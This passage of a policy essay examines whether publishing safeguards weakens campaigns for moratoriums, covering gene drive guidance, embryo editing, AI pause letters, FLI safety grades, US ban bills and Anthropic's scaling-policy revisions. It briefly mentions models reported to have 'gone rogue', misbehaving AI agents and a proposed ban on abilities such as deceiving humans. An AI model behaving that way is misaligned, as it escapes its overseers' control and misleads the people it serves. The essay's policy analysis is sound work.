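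Field trials are the hardest problem. The guidance recommends moving from small releases to larger ones, as regulators do for crops, but a small release of a self-sustaining drive may not stay small. Computer models could replace some trials, but properly checking a model of a spreading drive requires releasing the drive. The 2020 expert group noted this difficulty, and in Sirinathsinghji's view the later guidance does not fully address it.

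Sirinathsinghji suggests adding "cut-off criteria", which would require refusal when an assessment cannot reach the required certainty. The guidance would then work like a moratorium until the gaps in knowledge are filled. Developers who accept the list of uncertainties would presumably still object, because the rule would make each uncertainty a reason for refusal.

Some evidence from crops suggests that a settled method speeds up approvals. Paraguay adopted this approach after an agreement with a research foundation linked to the biotechnology industry, and Sirinathsinghji reports that the country then approved modified organisms faster. Critics of safeguards worry about this kind of growth, in which clearer rules attract activity. But a better method would also speed up approvals if the old one had been wasteful, so the Paraguayan case does not show that anyone was less safe.

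### Whether the critics should have stayed out

Many of the proposed moratoriums on gene drives would last at least until there is appropriate, precautionary oversight. Campaigners who join a drafting group therefore bring the end of the moratorium they want a little closer with every improvement they win, and they then have to explain why the document they helped to improve is still not good enough. Sirinathsinghji acknowledges that the guidance now captures some crucial risks but argues at some length that it lacks instructions for assessors on how to deal with them. This position is consistent, but it is much harder to turn into a slogan than "no gene drives".

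The critics would probably have lost more by staying out of the group. It adopted the general method over their objections, so it would very likely have done the same without them. Without their complaint about the conflict of interest, the mosquito section, which matters most for the first likely releases, might have stayed closer to the first draft. Supporters of gene drives can now point to the critics' participation, but if the critics had stayed out, supporters could have cited a document by government experts almost as easily.

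A boycott by the critics probably could not have stopped the guidance, which weakens the case for one. Only nine of the group's 30 seats went to observers, and some of those went to industry and developers.

### "Welcomed" in Cali

The parties to the Cartagena Protocol considered the guidance in Cali, Colombia, in 2024. Some wanted to endorse it, while others wanted only to acknowledge it because they doubted that it was precautionary enough. They compromised by agreeing to "welcome" the guidance, which is voluntary, and invited governments and others to use it.

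The distinction was soon lost outside the negotiations. Target Malaria reported that governments had "welcomed with appreciation" guidance aligned with international best practice. The *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024) from the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, a developers' network, described the guidance as "balanced, helpful" and in line with current best practice, and said that building the capacity to use it should now be a priority. Neither statement was dishonest, but a reader who had not followed the talks would not have guessed that some governments had resisted endorsing the text.

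Governments in Cali also changed direction on synthetic biology more broadly. Experts had been scanning for new technologies that might need oversight and had recommended further assessments. According to Third World Network, some countries, mostly ones that grow and export modified organisms, opposed continuing this work and proposed training and technology transfer instead. The conference then agreed to develop an action plan for building capacity. This was also a setback for critics, but these countries had commercial reasons that did not depend on the gene drive guidance.

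The same argument continued in the next round, in Nairobi in August 2026. Negotiators prepared a draft decision for the full conference, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), but its first paragraph still left open whether the conference "Adopts" or "Takes note". Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026) wrote in *CBD* that governments had only "inched forward" on how to assess new applications. Target Malaria's *CBD SBSTTA-28* emphasised that delegates repeatedly defended case-by-case assessment, although they still disagreed about precaution.

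The conference met in Yerevan, Armenia, and closed on 31 October 2026. Governments adopted nearly 50 decisions, including one on synthetic biology and one on assessing the risks of modified organisms. The closing press release, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), gives only the subjects of those two decisions and does not mention a moratorium on gene drives. The next conference is due in Ecuador in 2028. Sirinathsinghji reports proposals to use the method from the gene drive guidance in future guidance as well.

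### The clause in Motion 133

The most direct evidence that guidance can get in the way of a ban is in Motion 133, the moratorium that IUCN members rejected in Abu Dhabi in October 2025. The draft that went to the plenary noted in its preamble that the Cartagena Protocol, the WHO-branded guidance on modified mosquitoes and the new gene drive guidance already supplied a framework for assessing and managing the risks, which is one of the main arguments against halting releases.

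The clause also conflicted with the bracketed words in the next paragraph, which tied the halt to the lack of robust risk assessment frameworks. A delegate who read both could conclude that, even before the vote, governments had met the condition for ending the halt.

It also claimed too much. The version of the motion that IUCN put before the plenary covered any modified wild organism able to reproduce and spread in natural ecosystems, modified communities of microbes, and the release of genetic material meant to silence genes. One of the two guidance documents named in the clause deals with mosquitoes and the other with gene drives. Neither was written for modified corals or soil bacteria. The Cartagena Protocol is much broader, but it sets procedures for governments, and its protection depends on how well each government carries out its assessments.

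The plenary draft does not show who proposed the clause on guidance or whether the sponsors' first version contained it. The draft labels rival wordings "ORIG" and "ALT" in the title and in a paragraph on whether genetic engineering fits the values of conservation, but the guidance clause has no label. One suggested alternative would have replaced "moratorium" in the title with "precautionary deferment".

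The clause also has no brackets, unlike a nearby paragraph on the potential benefits of synthetic biology. That suggests nobody was still disputing it. The sponsors had been more careful in their explanatory note, where they stressed the releases that case-by-case assessment could not handle, which the clause left out. They may have let the clause through to win over governments that valued the existing rules, or they may have thought a line in a preamble would make no difference.

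IUCN's *8th Sitting vote results* (2025) show that on 15 October members approved five amendments to the motion and then rejected the motion itself. The results don't include the text of the amendments, so the clause may have changed or disappeared before the final vote. They also give no vote counts, and the single-vote margin comes from Truthdig's report.

If the margin was that small, the clause could have decided the result even if it had little influence on each member. Suppose 75 members voted no, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of having switched from yes because of the clause. The chance that at least one switched is about 53 per cent, and one vote would have been enough to reverse a one-vote defeat. But the clause may also have won votes, since a government that had helped to negotiate the Cartagena Protocol might have found it easier to support a motion that respected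 the treaty. If the clause attracted as many members as it put off, it did not reduce support for the moratorium on average.

Other explanations seem at least as good. The motion was very broad, and a member who feared gene drives in mosquitoes might still have wanted to allow a modified tree that resists disease. IUCN members had also adopted their policy of case-by-case assessment the day before, at the same meeting. The carbon tax experiments suggest that a weaker measure reduces support for a stronger one most when it is a finished alternative on offer, as this policy was. Beyond GM wrote in its report for GMWatch that members had rejected the moratorium and "instead" adopted the policy, although members could vote for both. In EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*, the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research welcomed the outcome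 as a vote of confidence in evidence-led policymaking.

The guidance would have existed even without the clause citing it. Delegates who thought the existing rules were enough could still have said so in the debate, and developers had already been making that argument in their briefings. So the clause probably mattered less than the existence of the documents it cited, and those probably mattered less than the policy. The best evidence for a larger effect would be a government that dropped its support for the moratorium and gave the guidance as its reason. Without such a case, the Abu Dhabi vote shows that opponents of a ban can get guidance cited in the ban's own text, but not whether this kept the ban from winning a majority.

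### He Jiankui and the conditions for editing embryos

No developer has yet claimed to have followed the gene drive guidance, but one has already claimed to have followed guidance on human embryo editing. In 2017 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in a report on human genome editing that doctors might one day be allowed to make changes that children would inherit, under strict conditions. The purpose had to be preventing a serious disease, there had to be no reasonable alternative, and the gene had to be a proven cause of the disease or a strong influence on it. The report also required close oversight and plans to follow the families for generations.

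In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited in an attempt to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The father had HIV, but clinics can already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the experiment failed the condition about alternatives. The embryos had no disease-causing gene to correct, and the work was largely secret. He Jiankui nevertheless reportedly considered the experiment consistent with the Academies' criteria.

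He Jiankui clearly used the conditions as cover while breaking them, but his case is weaker evidence that the conditions caused the experiment. Chinese investigators found that he had forged the ethical approval, and a person prepared to do that might well have gone ahead without any American report to cite. The Academies were also not calling for a ban, so their report offered expert conditions, not fallback guidance.

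The scandal strengthened the call for a ban. The organisers of a genome editing summit in Hong Kong, where the scientist presented the work, condemned it as irresponsible but said it was time to define a path towards proper clinical trials. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including some inventors of the editing technique, responded in Nature by calling for a global moratorium on editing that children would inherit. They suggested a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself.

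No binding global moratorium followed. Instead, an international commission convened by the US academies and Britain's Royal Society published a more detailed set of conditions in 2020. But many countries already prohibited the practice, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime from 2021. The Chinese government was responding to a scandal with a named offender, and the published conditions did not stop it from passing a prohibition.

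## Groups that call for an AI pause and also publish safeguards

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, has both called for a halt to advanced AI development and written safeguards for it. The academies that set conditions for editing embryos, by contrast, had not asked for a ban. Since March 2023 the institute has asked for a pause, advised governments on fallback rules in case no pause came, and graded companies on their safety practices. It has also called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task.

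### The pause letter and the brief beside it

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, the signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not ban all AI research or products already on the market.

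Under the letter's proposal, laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols that made new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers and policymakers would work "in parallel" on regulators, audits, liability for harm and the tracking of large computing facilities.

Three weeks later the institute published a brief for governments, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). It joined the two positions with the words "Regardless of whether the labs will heed our call", and went on to make seven recommendations:

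1. independent audits and certification before developers deploy certain powerful systems;
2. access to large amounts of computing power only after a risk assessment;
3. national AI agencies;
4. strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for harm from general-purpose systems;
5. watermarks in AI models, so that owners can trace leaked copies;
6. more public money for safety research, including a quarter of the resources of any national AI laboratory;
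7. standards for identifying AI-generated content and chatbots.

The institute conceded that governments might not finish all this in six months, but argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they worked. This makes the pause a means of getting rules, so opponents can easily reply that nobody needs it once the rules exist.

The brief's standard of safety was looser than the letter's. Under the certification scheme, a developer would have to show that it had taken appropriate measures and disclosed any remaining risks "deemed tolerable". The institute did not specify how much risk was tolerable or who would decide. It clearly wanted something tougher than existing American practice, since it criticised a voluntary US framework for letting organisations "accept" the risks they create for society. But a certificate is a licence, which is consistent with the letter only because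 the pause was temporary and the licence could come afterwards.

The laboratories did not pause. On 21 September 2023, as the six months ran out, the institute published a release titled *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Before Britain's AI summit that autumn, it also published a scorecard of governance proposals and its own safety standards policy, according to its *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023). Two years later the institute asked for something stronger than a pause, so if the weaker measure had replaced its call for a pause, as a critic could say, it did so only temporarily.

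### Report cards for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's best-known safeguard work is the *AI Safety Index*, a report card it publishes about twice a year. For the fourth edition (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and survey answers from five of the companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the overall grade is the average of the six area grades. One area, existential safety, covers how prepared a company is to control systems that match or exceed human abilities.

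| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

One objection to grading companies is that it implies a company can pass. The institute's grades give this objection some force. It reported that three companies failed, so the other six passed, including three with an F in existential safety. The institute wants superintelligence prohibited, but on its scale a company could earn a B+ while racing to build it with no credible plan for control, because an A (4.0) in five areas and an F in existential safety average 3.33.

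The institute has tried to guard against this reading. It wrote that even the strongest companies remained far from adequate, and it made endorsing the call to prohibit superintelligence one of its ten indicators for information sharing. But if reviewers weighted the ten equally, that indicator could change a company's overall score by only about 0.07 points, while the gap between a C+ and a B- is 0.4. The panel's conclusion helps the campaign more, because the panel insisted that companies honour their promises to pause as a "genuine and unilateral red line".

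It is hard to show that the grades have made companies safer. Of the eight companies in both editions, four did worse in July and one did better. The institute added two indicators and a reviewer between editions, so part of the change may come from the method. Grading has at least produced more disclosure. When the institute released the December 2025 edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called the companies' survey answers "a win for transparency", but xAI did not return the survey in July.

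### The October 2025 statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a one-sentence statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay until scientists broadly agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there was "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time among the signatories. The signatories were also politically mixed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The institute now reports 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter had six months after its launch.

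That growth is some evidence that two years of publishing safeguards had not reduced the institute's support. The evidence is weak because far more people had heard of AI by 2025 and the statement had more famous backers.

The conditions for lifting the prohibition are well chosen because no document can supply a scientific consensus or public support, whereas a new document could have met the bracketed condition in the IUCN draft. The Index could still affect the first condition, scientific consensus, because its graders are among the scientists whose agreement would count. Two of the seven graders, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, also signed the 2023 pause letter. A D+ for existential safety is an argument for keeping the prohibition, but if such a panel ever gave a company an A, that company would have a strong argument for lifting it.

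### What other groups ask for first

ControlAI, a nonprofit that briefs lawmakers in several countries, gives priority to banning the development of superintelligence. It says it has helped people in the United States send their representatives more than 195,000 messages urging a ban. In Canada, its *Campaign Statement* asks the government to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence. On its page for Germany, ControlAI makes the same demand and also invites the public to ask for a "surgical AI Bill", so it too asks for narrower legislation alongside the ban.

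Press coverage has made ControlAI's message milder. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) describes a coalition of more than 110 British lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. Press reports, such as California Insider's *More than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, presented the same coalition as a call for regulation. A lawmaker who supports regulation has not promised to vote for a ban, so the size of the coalition is weak evidence of how a vote on a ban would go.

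PauseAI, a protest movement founded in 2023, calls for a treaty to halt training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. Some pause campaigners also propose many other measures. *AI Policy Proposals* lists at least fifteen demands. The first is a cap on training at the level of GPT-4, and the fourteenth is liability for harm. The reason given for this order is that an extinction event could happen during training, before anyone deploys the system, and that no known method rules it out. If that is right, audits before release would come too late to prevent the worst danger, though they could still reduce others.

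Nate Soares, executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, signed the 2023 letter, but its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky refused. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that the letter asked for too little and that the halt should be indefinite and worldwide, though he thought a six-month pause was better than none. MIRI researchers have since drafted an international agreement to show how a prohibition could work. Such an agreement needs monitoring and inspection, but these rules are for enforcing a ban and don't tell a company how to continue development safely.

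None of these groups appears to refuse on principle to publish interim safeguards. Yudkowsky came closest when he declined to endorse a six-month pause because he thought it was too weak to solve the problem. He did not argue that safety rules would make a longer halt less likely.

### The dispute over doing both

The case for publishing safeguards starts from how slowly governments move. A demand only to stop gives state legislators and regulators nothing to do this year, especially if a halt needs an international agreement. Meanwhile, several American states have passed laws on advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers the relevant parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws as background for the July grades, and described the Illinois requirement for independent audits as a real way to hold companies accountable. A campaign that offered only a ban would have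 had little influence on those laws.

Opponents of doing both can answer that the safeguards do little about the danger that justifies the ban. The institute's own reviewers found that even the three leading companies had no explicit strategy for existential safety, and one called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another reviewer warned of "safety-washing", in which companies promote their product as safer than rivals' when the differences on the largest risks are marginal. A public ranking suits that kind of advertising because the top company can quote its rank and leave out its grade.

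Much of the disagreement is about which harm to count, as it was with the 1963 test ban. Safeguards could plausibly prevent many of the harms the institute describes, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm. If the aim is to protect those users, r (the share of harm removed) may be large enough to make safeguards worth publishing even if they somewhat weaken the call for a ban. But r may be close to zero if the aim is to prevent human extinction and the risk comes from building the system at all.

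Visible AI incidents are helping the campaign for a halt. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in August 2026, he cited researchers' use of AI to create new viruses and reports from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of models that went rogue. Safeguards that stopped such incidents without making superintelligence any safer would remove the best evidence campaigners have. That is a reason to state clearly what a safeguard doesn't cover, but a poor reason to withhold one that works, because people would come to harm for the sake of the argument.

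### What polls show about support for a halt and for rules

Poll results on a halt depend heavily on the wording. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported in 2025 that 30 per cent of Americans thought superhuman AI should never be developed. YouGov polling in Britain and the United States in 2023 found that 74 per cent thought policy should currently prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities", and 82 per cent preferred to slow AI development down. Differences in sample and year may explain part of the gap, but "never" is also a much stronger word than "currently". The 30 per cent figure also understates potential support for the October 2025 statement, because people who would accept superintelligence on strict conditions could sign it too.

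Regulating AI was about as popular as slowing it down. In the 2023 polling, 78 per cent supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 60 per cent would have wanted both a watchdog and a slower pace. The published figures combine several polls, so the real overlap is unknown, but with support this high, most people probably do not see the two as conflicting. Swiss voters similarly accepted both kinds of policy in their two drug votes of 2008.

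High support for both might not survive a choice between them, as the carbon tax experiments suggest.

### Two American bills for a halt

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the first of two halts, which they called a "reasonable pause", on 25 March 2026 in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law, according to an online forum post, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*.

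On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

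Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is broader than its name suggests, because it defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Casar also highlighted a ban on "precursor" abilities, including deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

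| Proposal | What would stop | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, and protocols that make systems safe |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and strong public support |
| Data centre bill, March 2026 | Building and upgrading AI data centres | An AI safety law |
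| Sanders–Casar bill, pause | Advanced AI development | Safety rules from a new department |
| Sanders–Casar bill, ban | Superintelligence | Nothing, because the ban is permanent |

Three of these halts end when somebody produces adequate safeguards, so a campaigner who publishes good model rules could shorten the halts. That is the intended result if the rules are strict, but if they are weak, a government can adopt them, declare the condition met and let development resume. The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence doesn't have this weakness, but Congress could pass the licensing system in the same bill without the ban, much as the Swiss parliament split its drug reform.

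Other politicians proposed milder measures around the same time. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct the federal standards agency to publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents, Common Dreams reported. The same day, the sponsors of three state safety laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), which described recent misbehaviour by AI agents as a "warning shot". Later that month, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the issue seriously but said "a more measured approach is necessary".

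Fortune reported that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Weaker rules that also cannot pass are unlikely to have taken votes from the ban. The ban may have encouraged the milder proposals by making regulation look moderate, or the same alarming summer may have prompted both. The timing fits all of these explanations, as well as the possibility that safeguards were displacing the ban.

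### Who has quoted the guidance and the grades

No company, official or opponent appears to have publicly cited the institute's recommendations or grades as a reason not to pause or ban AI. Opponents of the IUCN moratorium quoted the gene drive guidance, and opponents of an AI pause would be expected to do the same with the institute's safeguards if these were undercutting its call for a halt. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and described AI as a race that the United States was winning. According to Roll Call, Casar said that some in the technology industry objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Both objections concern competitors, and neither depends on whether existing safeguards are good enough.

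This silence is only modest evidence that the guidance is harmless. Sales pitches and private meetings with officials leave few public traces. Opponents may also have no use for the grades while the best is a C+, and they would have more reason to cite them if a company ever earned an A. The gene drive guidance had official standing, which makes it far more useful to quote than a campaigner's list of failings.

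People who have quoted the grades have mostly used them to ask for more control. The American Bazaar reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, responded to the December 2025 edition by complaining that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants". That is an argument for binding standards, and a company that met them could still legally build superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) read the July edition as a sign that voluntary safety was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. In the trade press, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) came closer to what critics fear, because it treated the grades as raising questions about "vendor governance", and a business choosing between vendors assumes it will buy from one of them. The article did warn readers that the scores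 were not certifications.

Supporters of a halt have also used the companies' own promises against them. In August 2026 Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, citing each company's past statements that it would stop or pause if its systems became too risky to control, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). The following month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI firms to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported. The companies' conditional promises to pause let Sanders accuse them of breaking their word. Such promises are less useful once a company rewrites them, and the Future of Life Institute had already reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped theirs.

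## AI companies' safety frameworks as an alternative to a pause

The Future of Life Institute wants a halt but also tells AI companies how to behave without one. The companies want to keep building, but several have published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards required for particular model abilities and the conditions under which the company would stop. A framework can be a more direct alternative to a pause than a campaign group's report card, because a government that would rather not order a halt can point to the companies' own promises.

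### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment has four parts. A capability threshold is an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving someone with an undergraduate science degree significant help in making a biological weapon. Tests show whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company must have a specified safeguard in place, such as filters that block dangerous answers, or security that stops thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Otherwise, the company stops training more powerful models, or holds back the one it has, until the safeguard is ready.

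Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher ones largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it better understood the models they would cover. In May 2025 it put level 3 into effect, mainly to keep its models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons.

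A moratorium and an if-then commitment can require the same safeguards but differ when a system's safety is uncertain. The moratorium that pause campaigners want would stop work until developers show that a system is safe, while an if-then commitment lets work continue until tests show that a model is dangerous. If the tests miss one dangerous model in five, the commitment lets that model go ahead without the extra safeguards. The moratorium would hold it back, along with many harmless models. The choice depends on how good the tests are and how much worse a missed danger is than a needless delay.

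Anthropic narrowed this difference in 2024, when it began requiring an argument that each model was still well short of a threshold. This put some of the burden of proof on the company, but it also judged the argument itself.

### The 2023 argument over conditional pauses

In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, published an essay titled *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right*. Hubinger welcomed pause campaigning because it built public support for regulation, but thought it lacked a coherent policy because the campaigners had not specified what would end a pause. A responsible scaling policy (RSP), by contrast, set out when a company had to pause and what it had to do before resuming. Hubinger hoped governments would later make such policies compulsory.

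A defender of the 2023 pause letter replied that development should halt by default until developers had shown their systems to be safe. On this view, even an RSP with precise conditions puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

Holden Karnofsky, who was then working to get companies to adopt RSPs, took a third position in his essay *We're Not Ready*. He wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. Since it was not, he supported RSPs as a compromise with people who saw less danger, though he worried that others would treat them as a substitute for regulation. His support was fallback guidance in the strict sense, since he backed safeguards for an activity he would have preferred to stop.

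Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture said some of his allies were less open about this. In a forum post that month, *Lying Is Cowardice, Not Strategy*, they described people who privately wanted AI progress to stop but publicly asked only for what seemed feasible, and they argued that this misled the public. Karnofsky's essay answered the charge in his own case. But a minister who reads an RSP learns only what the company will do, not how many of the policy's supporters wanted a halt.

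Much of the 2023 argument was about whether a company would keep its promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the policy's bolded promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's safeguards fell behind.

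### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic revised the policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. The table lists the changes that most affect when the company would stop.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards fall behind, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones. Full assessments every six months instead of every three |
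| 2.1 | March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic drops the general promise to pause and promises to delay only in two situations that depend on its rivals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic adds that it may pause in other situations too |
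| 3.4 | July 2026 | Anthropic narrows the definition of automated AI research that counts as crossing a threshold |

Anthropic's framework included an exception for rivals from the start, and the company later broadened it. In 2023 the exception applied only if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From 2024 it applied if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without matching safeguards. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

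Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divides the company's safeguards into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do, such as maintaining its level 3 protections. The second contains "industry-wide recommendations", which Anthropic thinks would keep the risk low if every developer followed them but says it cannot promise to follow alone. The policy moved security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers, including some states, to the second list.

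Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 of its safety framework meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The first is when it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

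The second situation will probably be rare. If Anthropic had four such competitors, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of having strong protections, the chance that all four had them would be only about 41 per cent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each one, and companies rarely show their rivals how well their security works.

Version 3.1 softened the change a little. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases that the two promises don't cover. This leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic. Its board must approve changes to the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must be consulted, but neither can hold the company to a promise it has dropped.

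The July revision also shows how hard it is to write a threshold. Anthropic wanted one for the point when AI begins to dramatically speed up its own development. Under version 3.4, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if "effective scale" (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow roughly 81-fold in a doubled year.

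The threshold is not crossed if automation greatly speeds up research while other sources of progress slow down, leaving the total pace unchanged. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might continue without accelerating. This is defensible, but it means that AI could be doing most of the work of building its successors without crossing the threshold. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation, though this may still be less than double the earlier pace.

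### Why the company gave up the promise

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests alone did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but uncertain results persuaded few people.

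The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and discussion in Washington had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that a single company probably could not meet the highest standards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

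AI companies face a collective action problem, in which each would prefer that everyone be careful but loses out if it is careful alone. If Anthropic paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Williams and Freund describe another justification Anthropic offered, that declaring a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it.

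These arguments are good reasons to doubt one company's promise, but they are also reasons to want a halt that covers every company, as the 2023 pause letter proposed. Williams and Freund make the related argument that a company which believes only regulation can solve the problem should campaign harder for it. In February 2026 they thought Anthropic was doing less than its own reasoning called for.

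### What the critics objected to

Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0 but later approved of it with reservations. They thought a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act, whereas a report in which a company admitted high risk while justifying a release would attract much less attention. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

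They also valued what Anthropic offered in exchange. It now publishes a "risk report" every three to six months that assesses the overall danger of its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it went ahead. It also publishes a roadmap of its safety goals. Both depend on the company's assessment of its own work. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a model is highly capable and the company has removed so much from the public report that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request one.

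Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed that admitting the change was better than hiding it, but insisted that Anthropic had broken a promise people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, quoted in the same post, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it, but that the company should still answer for abandoning it. He said the promise gave employees "social license" to work there and got critics to leave them alone.

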